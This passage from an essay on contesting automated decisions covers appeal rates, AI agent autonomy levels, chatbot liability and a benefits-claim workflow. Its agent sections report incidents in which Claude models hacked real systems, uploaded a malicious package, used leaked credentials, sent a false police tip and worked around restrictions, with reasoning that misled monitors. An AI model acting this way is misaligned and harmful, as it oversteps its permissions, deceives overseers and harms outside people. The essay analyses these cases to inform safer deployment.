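In the benefits office example, the rules left fewer mistakes than the trained model because challenges corrected three fifths of the rules' 600 mistakes. If challenges corrected only 21% of them, as in the insurance sample, 474 would remain, which is more than the 400 the model would leave if nobody appealed. Even if every challenge to a wrong decision succeeded, people would have to challenge nearly half of the rules' mistakes for the rules to still leave fewer than the model. People are unlikely to report mistakes that give them too much money, so those who got too little would have to challenge an even larger share of theirs.

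Medicare patients may also be more likely to appeal than benefits claimants, because a doctor has ordered the treatment and can file the appeal for them. Even a successful appeal can come too late. One insurer took five weeks to approve a scan for a woman with cancer of the womb, although the review found that her original request contained enough information.

### Would a clearer system lead to more appeals?

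The insurance data aren't direct evidence on this question, because they combine decisions by staff and by software and don't record how clearly the insurer explained each refusal. But some of the wrong refusals were based on simple rules. One patient still had pain and weakness in her hand five months after a fall, and her insurer refused an MRI scan because she had not had an X-ray first. Medicare has no such requirement, and the reviewing doctors said an X-ray might miss damage to muscles and ligaments. The insurer reversed the refusal on appeal. The rule was easy to understand, but to challenge it someone had to know that it wasn't in Medicare's own rules.

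Many people don't know that they can take a dispute outside the insurance company. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% weren't sure. A clear explanation of the refusal won't help them much unless the letter also tells them where to send an appeal. Murray-Rust and colleagues similarly argue that transparency should connect understanding with a chance to act.

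Who reviews an appeal also matters. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that large insurers overturned 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in HealthCare.gov plans. The 67% covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, so it is not comparable with the 81% for 2024. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The health department's watchdog has suggested that this may make insurers check their refusals more carefully. The programmes also differ in other ways, but a deployer could introduce automatic outside review without changing its model.

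Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of changes to their own data to see whether the decision would change. A woman who suspects that the bank has the wrong figure for her debt could enter the right one and find out at once whether it changes the decision. This would make a black box easier to challenge, but it would mostly help people who already suspect a mistake and have the time to look for it.

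A deployer can find some of the other mistakes by copying the Medicare investigators. Every few months, it could draw a random sample of refusals and have people who did not make the decisions check them against the full file. This would take staff time, but the deployer would no longer have to treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its decisions were right. If the reviewers found that one rule had caused many of the errors, the deployer could also reopen the cases of people who had never appealed.

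## AI agents: limiting autonomy so that actions can be explained and answered for

An AI agent carries out actions itself, whereas a credit score has no effect until a person or another program acts on it. An agent might read a claimant's file, email her landlord, update a government database and send her a decision, choosing each step based on the last. Someone who wants to challenge the result may have to question dozens of actions as well as the decision.

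### How agents differ from workflows

In a workflow, people fix the steps in advance. A benefits office could have a language model read each payslip, an ordinary program compare the total with the income limit, and a clerk approve the letter. Every claim would go through the same steps. With an agent, the office would give the model a goal, such as settling the claim, and access to email and the claims database. The model would choose the steps, which might differ between two similar claims.

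This freedom makes agents useful. If a payslip is missing, the workflow stops and waits for a clerk, while an agent can write to the employer. But it also makes agents hard to test. The trial of the eye-disease software IDx-DR could cover nearly everything the software does, because the software only refers patients or clears them. An agent that picks one of four actions at each of ten steps has more than a million possible routes (4¹⁰).

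Mistakes can also build up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from an error, it will complete a 50-step task correctly only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). This estimate is pessimistic because agents often notice and fix their own errors, but they can also take twenty more steps based on an early mistake.

An agent's actions can affect people who have never dealt with its deployer. A borrower who is refused a loan knows which bank to complain to, but someone whose website an agent has damaged may not know that an agent did it, let alone who was running it.

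### An agent's stated reasons

Many agents write out their reasoning as they work. An investigation by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows why relying on that log for an explanation can go wrong.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described all this as a simulation.

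Anthropic at first accepted that account. Its researchers then restarted the model from various points in the log, after editing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the model had been acting as it did because it believed nothing was real, weakening the grounds for that belief should have changed its actions. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

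The written reasoning also misled automated monitors. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of reckless behaviour, and found that they would have missed this incident because the reasoning led them to classify it as involving no real harm. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen caught it reliably.

Logs of an agent's reasoning are still worth keeping. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company and assumed that it was allowed to attack, which gave the investigators a good lead. But an agent's stated reasons are more text from the same model, unlike the terms a doctor reads in an additive model, which are the calculation itself. A record of the files the agent opened and the messages it sent is better evidence, and a deployer can collect it without relying on the agent's account.

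Testing that account, as Anthropic did, requires the full log, the same version of the model and staff who can run the experiment. A claimant has none of these, and a small deployer that rents its model from another company may not either.

### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It distinguishes five levels by the role left to the user. The last column below applies them to the benefits office.

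| Level | User's role | What the agent does | In a benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request while the user plans and decides | A clerk asks for a summary of a bank statement |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and the user can take over | The clerk and the agent divide up the file |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | The agent investigates and asks the clerk which evidence to trust |
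| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it is blocked or about to do something consequential | The clerk approves the letter |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision, and the user can only watch or switch it off | The clerk can read the log |

They argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from how capable it is. For example, a developer could require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one work alone on a simple task. An older scale by Morris and colleagues ties autonomy more closely to how general a system's abilities are, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares the two scales.

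Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which depends largely on an agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day without supervision and do little harm, while one with a web browser, an email account and a company credit card could do a great deal of harm even if it checks with its user every hour. A deployer can therefore take away tools, require more approvals, or both.

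They propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A certificate would cover one set of tools and one environment, so giving the agent access to a new database would mean renewing the certificate. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, already uses the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

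Measuring an agent's level of autonomy is harder. The proposed test first runs the agent alone, then adds human help until it succeeds often enough. An agent that fails alone but succeeds with advice would get a lower level, even if its developer lets it act without asking anyone. The test therefore mixes up how much help an agent needs with how much freedom it has, which the scale is meant to separate. A benefits office would find it more useful to know whether the agent can send a letter without a clerk's approval.

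### Who answers when the software is wrong

A small Canadian case from 2024 is the best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for what its chatbot tells people. Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's website chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, so Air Canada refused the refund.

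In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

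Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and anyone could compare it with the airline's written policy. Nobody had to explain how the chatbot worked, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about it. A deployer can be held responsible for a system whose workings are unexplained if the affected person has a record of what it did and a clear standard to judge it by.

This was a small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned false information rather than actions. But official guidance on agents takes the same approach to responsibility. The UK's data protection regulator said in a January 2026 report on agentic AI that organisations remain responsible for making sure the agents they use comply with data protection law. Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published the same month, advises organisations to limit which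 tools and data an agent can reach and to require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions.

Moffatt also had the advantage of having spoken to the chatbot. If an agent sends false information about someone to a third party, that person may never see it, and so can't take a screenshot.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 the Philadelphia police received an anonymous message about an unsolved murder from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, through a public website. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street where the murder happened, but the page it was responding to contained no description of a suspect.

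Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model had been generating example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing sample content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

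Anthropic discovered the message on 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), although a note in its own report says 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website had marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to police. The website's filter, rather than any safeguard of Anthropic's, therefore kept the harm small.

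A more explainable model would not have helped much here, since the reason for the message was fairly clear once someone read the log. The instructions listed what the model must not do, and nobody had thought to include tip forms. A list of permitted actions, such as reading pages and following links, would have ruled out the tip without anyone foreseeing it. Software that blocks any action not on the list would be even safer, because a model can ignore an instruction.

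The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). In another, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool on a university's website, so it exploited a flaw in the site's software to run commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5 found an access token for a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query the underlying database without paying the fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes most of these cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task, and says they had minimal real-world impact.

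Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they happened, so a deployer can't use it to estimate how often its own agent might do something similar. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off, so the rate for an office assistant should be far lower.

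Anthropic responded to the October cases by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Its new tools blocked every case in the report when it tested them, but it already knew about those cases, so the result is little evidence of how the tools would handle unforeseen behaviour. The company also acknowledged that training models to behave well is not enough by itself, at least in the short term.

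Cutting off the internet makes the tests less realistic, since an agent that will use live websites at work may behave differently on copies of them. The company accepted this loss of capability because it could not yet answer for what its agents might do.

### How much autonomy to allow

Margaret Mitchell and her co-authors argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people grow as users give AI agents more control. They want developers to avoid building agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They think semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

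Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of a fully autonomous agent may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow exceptions for tasks so complex that human involvement makes the result worse, and for closed environments where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world.

The exception for complex tasks is sound in principle, and a family doctor overruling IDx-DR would be an example. But a deployer has to show by testing that human involvement makes the results worse, which is much easier for a yes-or-no diagnosis than for an open-ended task. The exception for closed environments looks weaker after the 2026 incidents. Anthropic's security tests were supposed to be closed, but a mistake opened them and went unnoticed for months.

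Developers also recommend less autonomy for practical reasons. Anthropic's *Building Effective Agents* (2024) advises starting with the simplest solution that works and adding complexity only when needed, because agents often cost more and take longer. OpenAI's *A Practical Guide to Building Agents* (2025) suggests checking that a task needs an agent, since an ordinary program may be enough. Both companies sell the models that agents run on and would probably earn more from complicated designs, which makes this advice more convincing.

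One argument for giving agents more autonomy is that human attention is limited. If an agent takes 300 actions a day and a clerk needs 20 seconds to approve each one, she will spend 100 minutes on approvals, and by the end she will probably approve actions without reading them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that people using its coding agent approved 93% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests may have been fine, but someone who approves nearly everything can easily miss a request that should be refused. Feng and colleagues call this rubber-stamping, and worry that a badly behaved agent could exploit it to get risky actions approved.

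The clerk could use her time better if the agent asked her less often. If only 12 of the 300 actions send something outside the office or change a record, she could spend two minutes on each and finish in 24 minutes. The other 288 would go ahead without her approval. This works only if software other than the agent determines which actions need approval. An agent that judges which actions are consequential may get it wrong, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with the police form.

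### Whether a weaker model is easier to defend

The limited evidence from Anthropic's incidents doesn't support a general rule that less intelligent agents cause less trouble, though a cautious deployer might choose a smaller or older model on that assumption.

The false police tip came from one of the company's smaller models. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's newer models were also generally less likely to interpret evidence in ways that justified their actions. An office that chose an older model for safety might therefore get one that behaves worse.

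Anthropic suspects that changes in training explain the improvement, so this doesn't prove that greater ability makes models behave better. The newer models also took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is unclear what they would do on real systems. In another incident, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 stopped its attack once it realised its target was real. That may have been luck, because the model usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of the episode.

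A stronger model can also do more damage when it misbehaves. Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form open to any visitor, but breaking into the university's server took real skill. If a deployer must give an agent open access to the internet, a model that lacks such skills has some advantage. Removing that access reduces the risk from either model.

A deployer should therefore decide separately how strong a model to use and how much autonomy to give it. A weak model that misreads payslips creates errors for claimants to find, and its calculations are no easier to explain than a strong model's, because both are large neural networks. An office that wants to be able to defend its decisions would usually do better to use the most reliable model it can afford and strictly limit what it can do.

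### Teams of agents

Some deployers divide the work among several agents, for example by having one investigate a claim, another draft the decision and a third check it. Feng and colleagues warn that if every agent in a team is at level 5, the agents may communicate very little, which could make the team hard to steer, debug and audit.

An office also can't assume that a second agent will catch the first one's mistakes. Mythos 5's written reasoning would have misled Anthropic's monitors, and a checker that reads only the investigating agent's summary could be misled in the same way. The checker should also read the claimant's documents. Before relying on it, the office would have to put errors into some test claims and count how many it finds.

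A team of agents also makes it harder to work out what went wrong. If the investigating agent misreads a bank statement, the drafting agent repeats the figure and the checking agent approves it, the claimant gets a letter with no obvious place to start looking for the error. None of the agents can compensate her or appear before a tribunal, so the office still needs to name a person who answers for the decision.

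### A benefits claim in four steps

The benefits office can use a powerful language model without letting it decide anyone's claim. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that the office could borrow from. A language model turns text into structured statements, each linked to the passage it came from, and a separate program with fixed logic works out the conclusion. When a person changes something, the program recalculates the result.

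In their medical example, a system recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a disease and the drug treats it. If a doctor adds that the patient has a condition that makes the drug unsafe, the recommendation may change. A benefits office needs a simpler version, because the law already supplies most of the rules.

The claimant uploads her bank statements, payslips and tenancy agreement. The model fills in a fixed list of the facts that the rules need and links each one to the page and line it came from. It can't send messages or open any other files. Suppose it finds £12,000 in one account on 1 March and £8,000 in another on 10 March, and records savings of £20,000.

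**The claimant checks both figures**, which are shown next to the statements they came from. She moved £6,000 from the first account to the second on 5 March, so the model has counted that money twice. She marks the transfer, a clerk confirms it on the statement, and the total falls to £14,000.

The program decides by applying written rules, which set a savings limit of £16,000. It would have refused the applicant with £20,000, but it accepts her with £14,000 if her income is also low enough. It stores the facts, the correction and the version of the rules it used.

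**A named official hears appeals.** If the claimant still loses, the letter gives the rule and the fact that decided the claim, and names an official who can reverse the decision. The official can consider evidence the form has no field for, such as a court order that prevents the claimant from using the money.

The links make invented facts easy to spot, because the claimant can look at the line and see that the figure isn't there. They don't reveal what the model has left out, so the form has to show every fact the rules could use, including the blank ones. The claimant can then see that nobody has recorded her childcare costs.

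Even if the model gets each fact right 99% of the time, about 11% of claims that depend on 12 facts will contain a mistake (1 − 0.99¹²). Claimants will correct some of these, but they have little reason to report mistakes in their favour, and some will confirm a page of figures without reading it. This office should not treat silence as proof, as the Australian government did under Robodebt, and refuse someone merely because she failed to correct a form.

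A clerk could instead check the deciding fact in every proposed refusal. If 2,000 of 10,000 claims are due to be refused and each check takes five minutes, the checks would take about 170 hours. Reading all 10,000 files in full, at 20 minutes each, would take more than 3,300 hours. The office could use some of the time saved to check a random sample of approvals.

Separating facts from rules doesn't work when a "fact" is really a judgement. Under the rules, someone who lives with a partner might receive less money. If the model fills in "lives with partner: yes" because two names appear on a tenancy agreement, it has decided the hardest question in the case while appearing only to read a document. The form should record the two names, and a clerk should decide whether the people are partners living together. To test each field, the office could have two trained clerks fill it in separately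 for the same files. If they often disagree, the field calls for judgement and the model should not fill it in.

The design also does not make the rules fair or lawful. The office still has to check whether its rules affect some groups more than others, which the Dutch student grants agency failed to do for years. Under the EU's GDPR, a refusal by even a simple computer program is still an automated decision unless a person has real influence over the outcome.

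### The same claim handled by an agent

The office could instead give an agent the whole job of gathering evidence, deciding the claim, telling the claimant and updating the payment system.

| | Fixed workflow | Full agent |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Facts with their sources, corrections, version of the rules | A log of every action, with stated reasons that may be wrong |
| Reproducibility | The same facts and rules give the same answer | A new run may take another route or find changed websites |
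| Reversibility | The office can correct the decision and pay arrears | The office can't take back messages it has sent |
| Appeal | She disputes a fact, a rule or an official's judgement | She may also have to dispute actions she doesn't know about |

Even the workflow is not fully reproducible, because a language model can interpret the same statement differently when run again, and its supplier may retire it. But an official can explain and repeat a past decision years later without running the model, because the decision depends only on the stored facts and the rules. To repeat an agent's decision, the office would need the old model and a copy of all the input it had received.

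Reversibility matters most when an agent deals with other people. Suppose it emails the claimant's employer to ask about her hours, and the employer learns that she is claiming benefits. If she wins her appeal, the office can pay her what it owes, but it can't undo the disclosure. An appeal is a poor safeguard against this kind of harm, so the office has to prevent it by controlling what the agent can send.

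This comparison leaves out people who are entitled to benefits but give up because they can't find an old payslip or don't understand the form. They never get a decision, so they don't appear in the office's error rate or appeal records. The agent has an advantage here, because tracking down the missing document could help them more than a perfectly explained refusal would.

The office can get much of this benefit by using an agent for the search and keeping the decision in the workflow. The agent could look through the office's own records, tell the claimant what is missing and draft a letter to her employer that only she could send. If the agent looks in the wrong place, the claim waits for a clerk, and no one outside the office has heard about the mistake.
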